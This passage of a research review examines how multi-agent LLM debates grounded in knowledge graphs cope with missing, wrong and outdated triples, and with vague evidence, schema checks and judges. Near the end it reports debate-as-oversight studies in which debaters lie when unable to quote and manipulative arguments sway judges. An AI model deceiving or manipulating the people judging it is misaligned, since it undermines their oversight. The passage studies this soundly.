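The confusion matters most for new hypotheses, because scientists are looking for relations that nobody has recorded. A rule that deletes every claim without a triple would delete the original ideas and keep the restatements. Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeKG-CL*, give a sense of how much a graph can be missing. They compared the June 2021 version of PrimeKG with one they rebuilt from its sources as of July 2023, and found 5.83 million relations that the older version lacked. Under a strict rule, a debate in 2021 would have thrown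 out any of them that an agent proposed. (Most of the scientific news in these additions is probably modest, since notes on what genes do account for the largest share.)

A missing triple isn't evidence for a hypothesis either. PrimeKG's 129,375 entities form more than 8 billion possible pairs, and the additions cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. If a randomly chosen relation is missing from the graph, it almost certainly doesn't exist. An agent doesn't pick its hypothesis at random, though, so debaters have to argue for it on other grounds, such as facts about the two entities it would link.

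### Which gaps do the most damage

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems, none of which used debate, on 1,050 questions after removing up to about 30% of the triples supplied with each question. Removing triples at or next to the answer lowered F1 by 0.10 to 0.21 in every system, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for triples removed at random. Removing other facts about the entity in the question often did no harm and helped some systems, presumably by removing distractions. For a question about how metformin affects mTORC1, losing the triple that links TSC2 to mTORC1 would probably hurt more than losing a dozen other facts about metformin.

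Removing triples also did more damage when there were few to begin with. For four language models that read the triples directly, removing those near the answer lowered F1 by an average of 0.27 on questions with the smallest graphs and 0.07 on those with the largest. This is a problem for rare diseases, where *RareAgent* often had no useful paths.

### A graph agent and a text agent

One way to handle gaps in the graph is to add a second source. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a question into sub-questions and gives each to two agents. The graph agent starts from the relevant entity in Freebase and follows relations for up to three steps. The text agent retrieves Wikipedia articles and reads the three most relevant passages. Each agent proposes an answer with its reasoning. A judge agent compares the two, settles on one answer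 and rewrites the next sub-question to fit it. After at most six rounds, a model writes the final answer from the record of those rounds.

In one example, the question is which film featuring the actor Armie Hammer is in the US National Film Registry, a list of films chosen for preservation. The graph links Hammer to *The Social Network* but lacks the triple that places the film in the registry. In the first round, the graph agent finds the film and the text agent finds nothing useful. In the second round, the graph agent is stuck, but the text agent finds a passage about the registry.

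The agents can see earlier answers in the shared record, but they don't rebut each other. The judge reconciles their answers. Either agent can fall back on the model's parametric memory when its source fails. Since both run on the same model, the judge may then see two answers that match because they come from the same parametric memory.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on two kinds of incomplete graph. Earlier researchers had made the first kind by taking 1,000 questions from each of CWQ and WebQSP and randomly deleting 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the triples on the route to the answer. The second kind had real gaps, which Liu and colleagues found by giving a model current Wikipedia articles and having it write questions about facts that Freebase lacked. They then filtered and rewrote the questions by hand. Of the 200 questions in the resulting dataset, IKGWQ, 38 involve an entity missing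 from the graph and 162 involve only missing relations.

All the systems below ran on DeepSeek-V3. Generate-on-Graph is an earlier system that fills gaps with triples the model writes from memory.

| System | IKGWQ | CWQ, 40% deleted | WebQSP, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, step by step | 51.0% | 54.3% | 66.3% |
| Think-on-Graph | 46.5% | 52.0% | 70.2% |
| Generate-on-Graph | 49.5% | 60.4% | 78.1% |
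| Debate over Mixed-knowledge | 84.5% | 62.0% | 81.7% |

Liu and colleagues describe the 84.5% as a 70.7% improvement on the strongest baseline, but that baseline, Generate-on-Graph, did slightly worse than the model with no graph. IKGWQ's questions came from Wikipedia, which the text agent searches and none of the other systems had access to, so the result mostly shows how much it helps to have a source that contains the answer. On the other two sets, the gains over Generate-on-Graph were 1.6 and 3.6 points.

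The text made up for only part of the information missing from the graph. With a complete graph, the system scored 73.3% on CWQ, 19 points above the model alone, but its lead fell to under 8 points when 40% of the key triples were missing.

Liu and colleagues also ran each agent alone, and the two together did clearly better than either one. On IKGWQ, the graph agent alone did about as well as a model with no graph. They did not give both sources to a single agent, so we can't tell whether the debate added anything beyond the second source. Their method used only about 10% more tokens than Generate-on-Graph.

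When a model fills gaps in the graph from memory, its answers can become less accurate. On 100 IKGWQ questions, GPT-4o scored 58% alone and 45% inside Generate-on-Graph, which fills gaps this way. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes a system that instead recovers missing facts from the rest of the graph. It consistently outperformed Generate-on-Graph on incomplete graphs. It also still outperformed Think-on-Graph when both used stronger models, so better reasoning alone doesn't make up for missing triples.

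Wikipedia would be a weaker backup in medicine. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) searched drugs' Wikipedia articles and PubMed abstracts for 3,444 PrimeKG facts about which diseases a drug treats or could make worse. The text named the exact disease for only 22.5% of the facts. For another 13.3%, it named a broader group of diseases, which can mislead models.

### When partial evidence is worse than none

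Joren and colleagues call evidence sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Suppose a snapshot links metformin to AMPK and AMPK to TSC2 but has nothing on mTORC1. That is insufficient for a question about metformin and mTORC1, and a careful agent would decline to answer. (The definition doesn't require the evidence to be true, so a snapshot with a wrong triple can be perfectly sufficient.)

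Joren and colleagues found that models declined fewer questions when given retrieved documents. The drop was largest in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. Their best remedy was a separate program that decides when to answer, using the model's stated confidence and a second model's assessment of whether the evidence is sufficient. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

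Joren and colleagues classed both partial and irrelevant evidence as insufficient, but Rayeed and colleagues separated the two. In one example of partial evidence, PrimeKG records that lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but the retrieved page mentions only hyperlipidemia. The models had to choose among five diseases or answer that there was not enough information.

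Compared with having no page, a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its group made three small open-weight models decline to answer 28.5 percentage points more often. A page that named only the group raised the rate by 14.7 points. The 13.8-point difference came from the models guessing when the page named the group, and more of those guesses were wrong (7.7 points) than right (6.1 points).

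To check that the group's name was responsible, the researchers edited 130 pages that named the exact disease. The models declined 17.4 points less often when the researchers replaced the disease's name with the group's than when they deleted the whole sentence. The test also covered species, with much the same result.

Telling the models to decline if the page named only a broad category did not solve the problem. They declined more often on every kind of page, including pages that contained the answer, and 35% to 52% of their answers on the vague pages were still wrong. A model with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate on these pages than one with 7 billion. Nobody ran the test on a leading model of 2026, which might do better. The multiple-choice format may also have encouraged guessing. On a smaller set of questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a vague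 page, and 17.5% to 45% of the answers correctly gave the broad category.

A knowledge graph can mislead a debater in the same way when it records a drug's effect on a family of proteins and the question is about one member. A confident opponent could make the problem worse. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma declined to answer on partial evidence 14.3 percentage points less often when the conversation already contained a confident answer from the assistant. An insistent user made two other models decline more often, so it is hard to predict how an insistent opponent would affect a debater.

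### Wrong and outdated triples

A wrong triple is harder to handle than a missing one because it looks like evidence. Every debater will have read it, and a claim that cites it will pass an identifier check. An opponent that knows the triple is wrong can cite only its own memory.

Curated graphs contain errors. Lin and colleagues checked 225 items in the Clinical Knowledge Graph, a large biomedical graph assembled from other databases, against two protein databases and published papers, and found 96 problems. Of 100 checks on entities, such as whether a protein's entry still existed in the source database, 29 failed. Of 125 checks on relations, 67 failed, either because the graph contained a relation that the sources contradicted or because it lacked one that they confirmed. The items aren't described as a random sample, so these figures are not an error rate for the whole graph.

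A team of agents was then asked to find the problems. A leader planned the work, one agent looked up the item in the graph, and another checked it against the databases or the literature. With GPT-4, the team was right on 64.5% of the checks against databases and 61.5% of those against papers. That isn't much better than calling every item correct, which would have scored about 57%. With Llama 3 70B, the team scored around 40%, often because it found the answer and then kept talking instead of submitting it. These are models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

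Graphs also go out of date. Of the 8.1 million relations in PrimeKG in June 2021, 889,012 (11%) were gone from the version that Radwan and colleagues rebuilt for July 2023. Some had been corrected or withdrawn, but others disappeared because a source had retired the vocabulary they used. The researchers could re-query only nine of the source databases. DrugBank, a major source of drug facts, was not among them because of its licence, so the comparison can't show how stale PrimeKG's drug facts are. Hetionet, released in 2017, has had no process for updates since then, according to *Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (2026).

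Training a model on newer data doesn't always remove the old facts. Radwan and colleagues trained several link predictors on the changing graph. One type ranked surviving relations about 11 times higher than removed ones, while another barely distinguished them. A checker like the one in *KGARevion*, which predicts whether a triple is true, could keep accepting facts that the databases have dropped.

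### Open questions and long answers

Most of these tests have short answers that a graph either contains or lacks. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026), in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, consider a more open-ended question, such as what people use microwave ovens for. A model working from memory might list reheating food, cooking simple meals and, falsely, charging electronic devices. A model restricted to a graph might answer only that microwaves reheat food, which is true but omits cooking because the graph does.

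Checking the answer after the model has written it keeps more of the content, but a long answer mixes different kinds of statement. The graph may contain evidence that microwaves defrost food but nothing about whether they can sterilise medical equipment, and no graph can settle whether they are the best kitchen appliance. Dolci and colleagues propose splitting answers into claims and labelling each as supported, unsupported or uncertain. They would treat opinions and creative work, including forming hypotheses, separately, but they have not yet tested the proposal.

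It makes sense to exempt a new hypothesis from checking, but the facts it starts from should still be checked. For example, an agent that proposes a new use for metformin should have to show that the drug activates AMPK.

Dolci and colleagues also suggest scoring uncertain claims by how closely they resemble what is already in the graph. This could penalise the most original ideas, as DebateGraph's filter might.

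### Letting agents answer "not in the graph"

The simplest precaution is to tell agents to report gaps. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. After Mohammadi added one sentence telling them to answer only from the material and point out what it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

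This pilot covered 30 cases about subjects such as visas and university admissions. Its success doesn't contradict Rayeed and colleagues' result, because its material usually had nothing specific on the missing part, whereas their pages came close to the answer. An instruction may be enough when the source has nothing specific on the missing part, but not when it contains something close to the answer.

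Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, the material said that "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test, but the output said that the required score was 6.5. A stronger judge model found added claims like this in 17% of the parts that Claude had material for and 19% of the parts that Llama had material for. The original judge had found them in 2% and 8%.

Letting agents decline can also lead them to decline questions they could answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 did this on about 26% of answerable questions, though it was very good at declining when evidence was missing. An agent that reports a gap during a debate should therefore include what it searched for, so that an opponent can tell whether the graph lacks the fact or the search was poor.

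Separate labels for unsupported and contradicted claims can keep a gap from turning into a denial later in the debate. It would help to add one for claims that the graph supports only in a broader form. The entry for vitamin B12 might look like this:

```
Claim:     Metformin lowers vitamin B12.
Status:    Not in the graph
Searched:  "vitamin B12", "cobalamin"; all relations of metformin
Snapshot:  saved 1 December 2026
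Sources:   version and date of each database
```

Debaters could still argue for the claim, but the judge would know that it rests on something other than the graph. Researchers who score debates need to make the same distinction. Rayeed and colleagues found that some of the answers they had marked wrong were valid drug uses that PrimeKG didn't list.

The entry gives the date of each source as well as the date of the snapshot, because a copy of Hetionet saved yesterday still contains facts from 2017. A judge who sees that a decisive triple is nine years old has a reason to look it up before relying on it.

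## Can later searches, automatic checks or a judge catch what the first retrieval missed?

Only a later search can retrieve a fact that the first one missed. An automatic check or an opponent can show that a claim lacks support, but can supply the missing fact only from memory. In the tests so far, repeated searching made debates only slightly more accurate, and one common kind of automatic check flagged right answers nearly as often as wrong ones. Judges did better when they could verify the debaters' quotations, though rhetoric could still mislead them.

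### Searching again in every round

MADKE's debaters can't add to their pool of search results once the debate begins, but those in *Tool-MAD* can search again in every round. One debater searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles and the other the live web. Each query returns three documents.

In the first round, each debater writes a query based only on the claim. In later rounds, it reads its opponent's last answer and its own last query, then keeps that query or writes a new one. One debate was about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in during his career. The early queries returned figures for single seasons, and the debaters answered that they didn't have enough information. A later query for the career total returned 1,860.

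The system scores every answer for faithfulness and relevance. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved documents support, as judged by a language model. To score relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer might be responding to, and a program measures how closely they resemble the original question. The debate ends early only if both debaters give the same answer and both answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Otherwise, after three rounds, a judge reads the debate and the average scores and decides.

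The faithfulness threshold can let an invented claim through. An answer with three supported statements and one invented one scores 0.75 and passes.

The researchers tested 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. The table gives the percentage of claims that each system labelled correctly with GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Debate from memory | MADKE (fixed pool) | *Tool-MAD* | Same, but both debaters search Wikipedia | Same, but both debaters search the web |
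|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 71.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| FEVEROUS | 36.5 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| FAVIQ | 68.0 | 75.5 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| AVeriTeC | 36.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Average | 52.9 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 63.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain over MADKE was 3 points, or 24 claims out of 800. With Llama-3.3-70B the gain was 17.5 points, but there MADKE scored lower than the model alone, so MADKE's fixed pool is probably not the only reason for the gap.

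New queries contributed little to these results. When the debaters had to search for the original claim in every round instead of writing new queries, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS and 1.0 on AVeriTeC, and stayed the same on FAVIQ. Having two different sources raised accuracy by about 8 points. Debaters that could write new queries but shared one source did worse than MADKE with its fixed pool. Since a snapshot can also draw on several sources, it seems debaters can get most of the benefit without searching during the debate.

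The system also beat MADKE on two sets of medical questions, by 77.0% to 74.0% on MedQA and by 29.0% to 21.5% on PubMedQA. PubMedQA questions normally have three possible answers (yes, no or maybe), so random guessing would score about 33%. If the researchers kept that format, both systems scored below chance, and the PubMedQA result is weak evidence about either.

### Debating what to search for

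Agents can also debate the search itself. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved documents. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Debate-Augmented RAG, in which agents hold one debate about the search and another about the answer.

In the retrieval debate, a proponent argues that the current queries and results are good enough. A challenger looks for gaps and proposes dropping, rewording or adding queries. A judge picks one of the two positions, and the debate ends when the queries stop changing or after three rounds.

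In the response debate, the proponent answers from the retrieved passages, while the challenger answers from what it learned in training. Each reads the other's answer and revises its own, and a judge then chooses between the two final answers. In one example, the question is whom Fez marries in the sitcom *That '70s Show*. The proponent first named Nina, a girlfriend mentioned in one passage, although another passage stated that Fez marries Laurie Forman. The challenger wrongly named Jackie. After reading that answer, the proponent went back to the passages and changed its answer to Laurie.

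Hu and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows the system's average accuracy over three datasets of single-fact questions and two of multi-step questions. The sixth, StrategyQA, has yes/no questions that require common sense.

| Version | Single-fact | Multi-step | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, no debate | 45.5% | 20.3% | 62.6% |
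| Retrieval debate only | 45.0% | 22.1% | 64.6% |
| Response debate only | 44.1% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| Both debates | 45.4% | 29.8% | 69.2% |
| Both debates, same passages for both sides | 43.5% | 26.0% | 68.2% |

The system helped with multi-step questions and made no difference to single-fact ones. Most of the gain came from the response debate. The retrieval debate rarely expanded the search, and the system finished with an average of only 1.06 to 1.17 queries per question.

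The response debate helped even when the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. On 338 such questions from one multi-step dataset, it raised accuracy from 7.1% to 19.2%. Hu and colleagues count this as robustness to poor retrieval. Some of those answers may have been inferences from the passages or lucky guesses, but many probably came from the challenger's memory. A grounded debate would have to mark answers from memory as unsupported, even when they are right.

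More discussion didn't always help. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 33.4% after one round of the response debate to 30.8% after three. Hu and colleagues blame "problem drift", in which agents in a long debate add complications and move away from the question.

### The case for keeping the evidence fixed

A live search makes a debate hard to repeat. One debate in *Tool-MAD* was about a claim concerning the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida. The web search found that the chief had recently died, which contradicted the claim, but the dataset's older label still marked the claim as true. The debater with the newer information would therefore have lost a point.

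Access isn't equal either. In the same system, each debater reads its opponent's answer but not the documents behind it.

Accuracy fell when both sides had the same passages, as the last row of the table above shows, which is evidence against equal access. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with the same passages accept them too readily. The drop was 6.8 points on one dataset, 3.4 on another and 0.8 to 1.6 on the other four, so the benefit of unequal access varies widely. That benefit may come from having a second answer that the passages haven't influenced. If so, organisers could ask one agent for an answer from memory, clearly labelled as such, and then give every agent the full snapshot for the debate, though nobody appears to have tested this.

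Using fixed evidence also takes less computation. Debate-Augmented RAG made an average of 10.4 model calls and 2.1 searches per question on StrategyQA. *Tool-MAD* ruled out large-scale repeated trials as too expensive, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 6 points either way on each dataset.

A knowledge graph allows a compromise that the live web doesn't. Organisers can save a copy of the whole graph, not just the triples from the first query, and let agents search that copy during the debate. The same query will then return the same triples next year. If every agent and the judge receive the new results before the next round, access stays equal too. The record of a later search might look like this:

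```
Snapshot 1:    T1, T2, T3 (saved before round 1)
New query:     metformin; concentration; tumour
Requested by:  Agent B, after round 1
Result:        nothing found
Shown to:      both agents and the judge, before round 2
```

A later search of the same graph can correct a poor first query, but it can't find a fact that the graph lacks.

### Comparing claims with past cases

A system can also check what the agents wrote after they finish, instead of searching again. In *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support*, Tan, Kurfess and colleagues (2026) did this for teams looking for missing people. The task isn't scientific, but the method of extracting claims and comparing them with a graph could apply to science.

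A language model extracts claims about the missing person's probable terrain and condition from the agents' reports. A program then looks up each claim in a graph built from about 12,000 past incidents, which records how often each outcome occurred for each type of person. In one example, an agent was 85% confident that a 72-year-old with dementia was in mountainous terrain. Only 8% of 1,247 past dementia cases ended in such terrain, so the system flagged the claim for human review.

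The program treats a claim as suspicious if the outcome occurred in fewer than 15% of past cases, or if the agent's confidence exceeds the historical rate by more than 40 percentage points. It accepts the claim, rejects it, flags it or labels it uncertain, depending on how well the claim fits the past cases. It also labels a claim uncertain if the graph doesn't include the type of person the claim is about.

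The researchers ran 100 simulated searches with two claims each and repeated the test five times. Of the agents' claims, 51.6% were right, compared with 71.0% of those the system accepted. But the system accepted only 46.3% of all claims. For every 200 claims, it accepted about 93, of which 66 were right, and held back another 37 that were also right. About 41% of the claims it rejected outright were right.

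The past cases were much more useful than the agents' own confidence. Accepting only claims that the agents gave at least 90% confidence kept a quarter of them and raised accuracy to just 53.9%, because the agents tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

However, the check measures how common an outcome is, not whether it happened, and a lost hiker does occasionally turn up in a town. In science, a surprising claim may be the most valuable one in the debate, and a filter that favours typical outcomes would hold it back. Most biomedical graphs also record only that a relation exists, not how often it holds. KnowHD, which compares small claims with triples and papers, is closer to what a scientific debate would need.

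### What a schema check can detect

Some systems check an agent's work against the graph's ontology, a formal description of the types of entity in the graph and the relations allowed between them. If an ontology specifies that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person, a program can flag a query for Dublin's birth date. The check is attractive because it needs no language model and the ontology often exists already.

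Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested how well this works in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* Seven models each answered 210 questions three times by querying the reviewed part of the protein database UniProt. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that a program could check. The researchers compared UniProt's curated ontology with one derived from patterns in the data and others that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary of the data with the names masked.

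| Ontology | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Curated by experts | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Written by a model, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% |

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. At these rates, the curated ontology would flag about 38 of the 200 wrong answers and 134 of the 800 right ones. Only 22% of the flags would fall on wrong answers, compared with 20% if answers were flagged at random. In the study, the curated ontology's flags were 1.6 percentage points more precise than random flags, a difference that could be due to chance.

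Many false alarms came from the ontologies rather than the answers. UniProt's ontology requires one property to have decimal values, but all 139 of its values in the data are whole numbers. The ontology of the reaction database Rhea leaves out four properties that the data uses at least 15,000 times each. Other false alarms came from the closed-world mistake, applied to the description of the graph instead of its facts. The checks treated missing information as a violation, for example when the data didn't state an entity's type.

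The checks also missed errors of meaning. The researchers altered correct queries so that they still ran but answered a different question, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. With each of the three kinds of ontology in the table, the checks caught none of the 245 changes of this sort, and between 0% and 6% of cases in which one entity replaced another of the same type. The most common real mistakes that the checks missed were following the wrong path through the graph and applying the wrong filter.

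The same limits would apply to claims about metformin. Suppose an ontology allows "inhibits" only when the object is a protein or a protein complex.

| Claim | Result of a schema check |
|---|---|
| Metformin inhibits type 2 diabetes. | Flagged, because a disease is the wrong type of object |
| TSC2 activates mTORC1. | Passes, although the graph records that TSC2 inhibits it |
| TSC2 inhibits mTORC2. | Passes, although the triple is about mTORC1 |
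| Metformin lowers vitamin B12. | Flagged if the ontology's authors left out "lowers", although the claim is true |

A check can therefore confirm that a claim has a permitted form, but someone still has to compare it with the triples.

Flags did little harm when they only made the agent try again. After a flag from the curated ontology, the models corrected 28.3% of their wrong answers and changed only 1.0% of their right answers to wrong ones. For the model in the example above, that would be a net gain of about nine right answers in 1,000. In a debate, though, a judge who saw the same flags might discount 134 right answers. Organisers should find out how often a check flags right answers before they show its results to a judge.

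Orzechowski and colleagues also had a language model review each answer along with the question, the query and the results. The model caught more errors than either the curated or the data-derived ontology, and its flags were 15.8 points more precise than random ones. But when the agents read its reasons and tried again, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Debate could do similar damage, because an opponent also gives an agent reasons to reconsider.

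### When debaters correct each other and when they conform

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles to study how agents respond to disagreement, because every step in these puzzles has a definite right answer. Each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either, and the agents have to work out each character's role. The agents, usually three different models, propose a full solution, then discuss one character at a time and revise their answers. A majority vote settles each role, and a stronger model breaks ties.

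Over the course of the debates, the share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Individual agents improved too, so the tie-breaker can't explain the whole gain. But working through the puzzle one character at a time gave the agents more chance to reason, which might have helped even without debate.

Agents that began in a correct majority were still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority seldom changed their answers, and weak models hardly ever did. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but in one team Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%.

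A team's accuracy before the debate was the best predictor of its final accuracy. Teams also did better when they began without a clear majority, probably because too few agents shared any one position to sway the rest. Showing agents each other's confidence, changing the order of discussion and adding a second pass made no significant difference.

Wu and colleagues had another model rate the arguments. Agents that followed well-reasoned arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while accuracy was usually below 55% for those that didn't. Weak models had difficulty recognising which arguments were sound.

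A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, which is rarely true of a scientific question. The closest equivalent in a grounded debate is a dispute about what follows from the snapshot, such as whether T1, T2 and T3 together imply that metformin inhibits mTORC1. The puzzle results suggest that if most agents misread the path, the others will have trouble correcting them. Organisers can reduce the pressure to conform by collecting written answers before discussion and assigning one agent to oppose the majority.

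### Verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, assigned the two debaters opposite answers, so they weren't supposed to converge, though debaters with the wrong answer sometimes conceded. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which only the debaters could read. When a debater quoted a passage, a program searched the story for those exact words and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

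They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. In the other, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

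Much of the benefit came from quotations. Model judges were less accurate when the debaters could not quote, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were most accurate when the debaters could only quote. This suggests giving the judge the cited triples and passages separately from the debaters' interpretation of them.

The program that checks quotations works much like an identifier check. It confirms that the words appear in the story, but not that they answer the question. Model judges also sometimes accepted quotations that the program had marked as unverified. When human judges picked the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer had made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. The story contained the evidence, but the judge never saw the useful part.

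A model judge that could read the whole story still did better than one that relied on debate, scoring 92.5%. If a snapshot contains only three triples, the judge should read them. Debate is more useful when there are hundreds of triples and passages, because the debaters can direct the judge to the ones that matter. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to questions that need that much evidence, such as those where debaters would have to quote the scientific literature.

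### What later studies of judges found

Later experiments support some of these findings. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), three studies from 2023 and 2024, including the one by Khan and colleagues, all found that judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser who is wrong half the time.

Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone is less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate reliably beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge in a grounded debate can read the same snapshot as the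 debaters, so the debaters would have to be better at interpreting it.

Later searches and automatic checks may not be able to help a weak judge indefinitely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the gap in ability between the models grew.

Carro and colleagues also ran their own debates on 10 scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with no shared source to quote. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

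Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where random guessing between the two options would score 50%. A single adviser made no significant difference. These judges did much worse than those given verified quotations in the earlier study, but the questions and participants also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much quotations would have helped.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Adding more model judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Organisers who want several model judges should therefore mix the models, as they might for the debaters.

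Shared evidence doesn't protect a judge from rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative arguments swayed people even though both sides used the same fixed evidence.

### Which failures each remedy can reach

None of these experiments measured how often agents answered from memory, cited irrelevant facts, invented mechanisms or overstated weak links. The table therefore relies on judgement about how each remedy works.

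| Failure | Later search | Automatic check | Opponent and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Can supply evidence, but can't make the agent use it | Catches claims with no citation, but not citations added afterwards | Can demand a citation, but can't tell whether it shaped the answer |
| Citing an irrelevant fact | Little help, and may add more irrelevant facts | A claim-by-claim comparison can catch it, but a schema check can't | Can point out that the fact doesn't bear on the claim |
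| Inventing a mechanism | Can look for the missing link | Can mark the unsupported step, but may also mark sound inferences | Can ask for evidence of the missing step |
| Overstating a weak link | Can look for stronger evidence | Can compare the wording of the claim with the relation in the triple | Can quote the relation, if the judge understands the difference |

Opponents can catch the widest range of failures but are the least predictable remedy. An opponent may miss the problem, agree with the majority or talk an agent out of a right answer. A program is more consistent, so it makes sense to have one compare each claim with its cited triple before the opponent replies. The opponent can then focus on whether the evidence justifies the conclusion.

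All three remedies could apply to the earlier claim that metformin lengthens human life. A program that reported on each statement separately could flag it, an opponent could explain why the cited path doesn't support it, and a search for human trials might find evidence for or against it. If the search found nothing, the judge should record the claim as unsupported, even if the agent that made it argued better.
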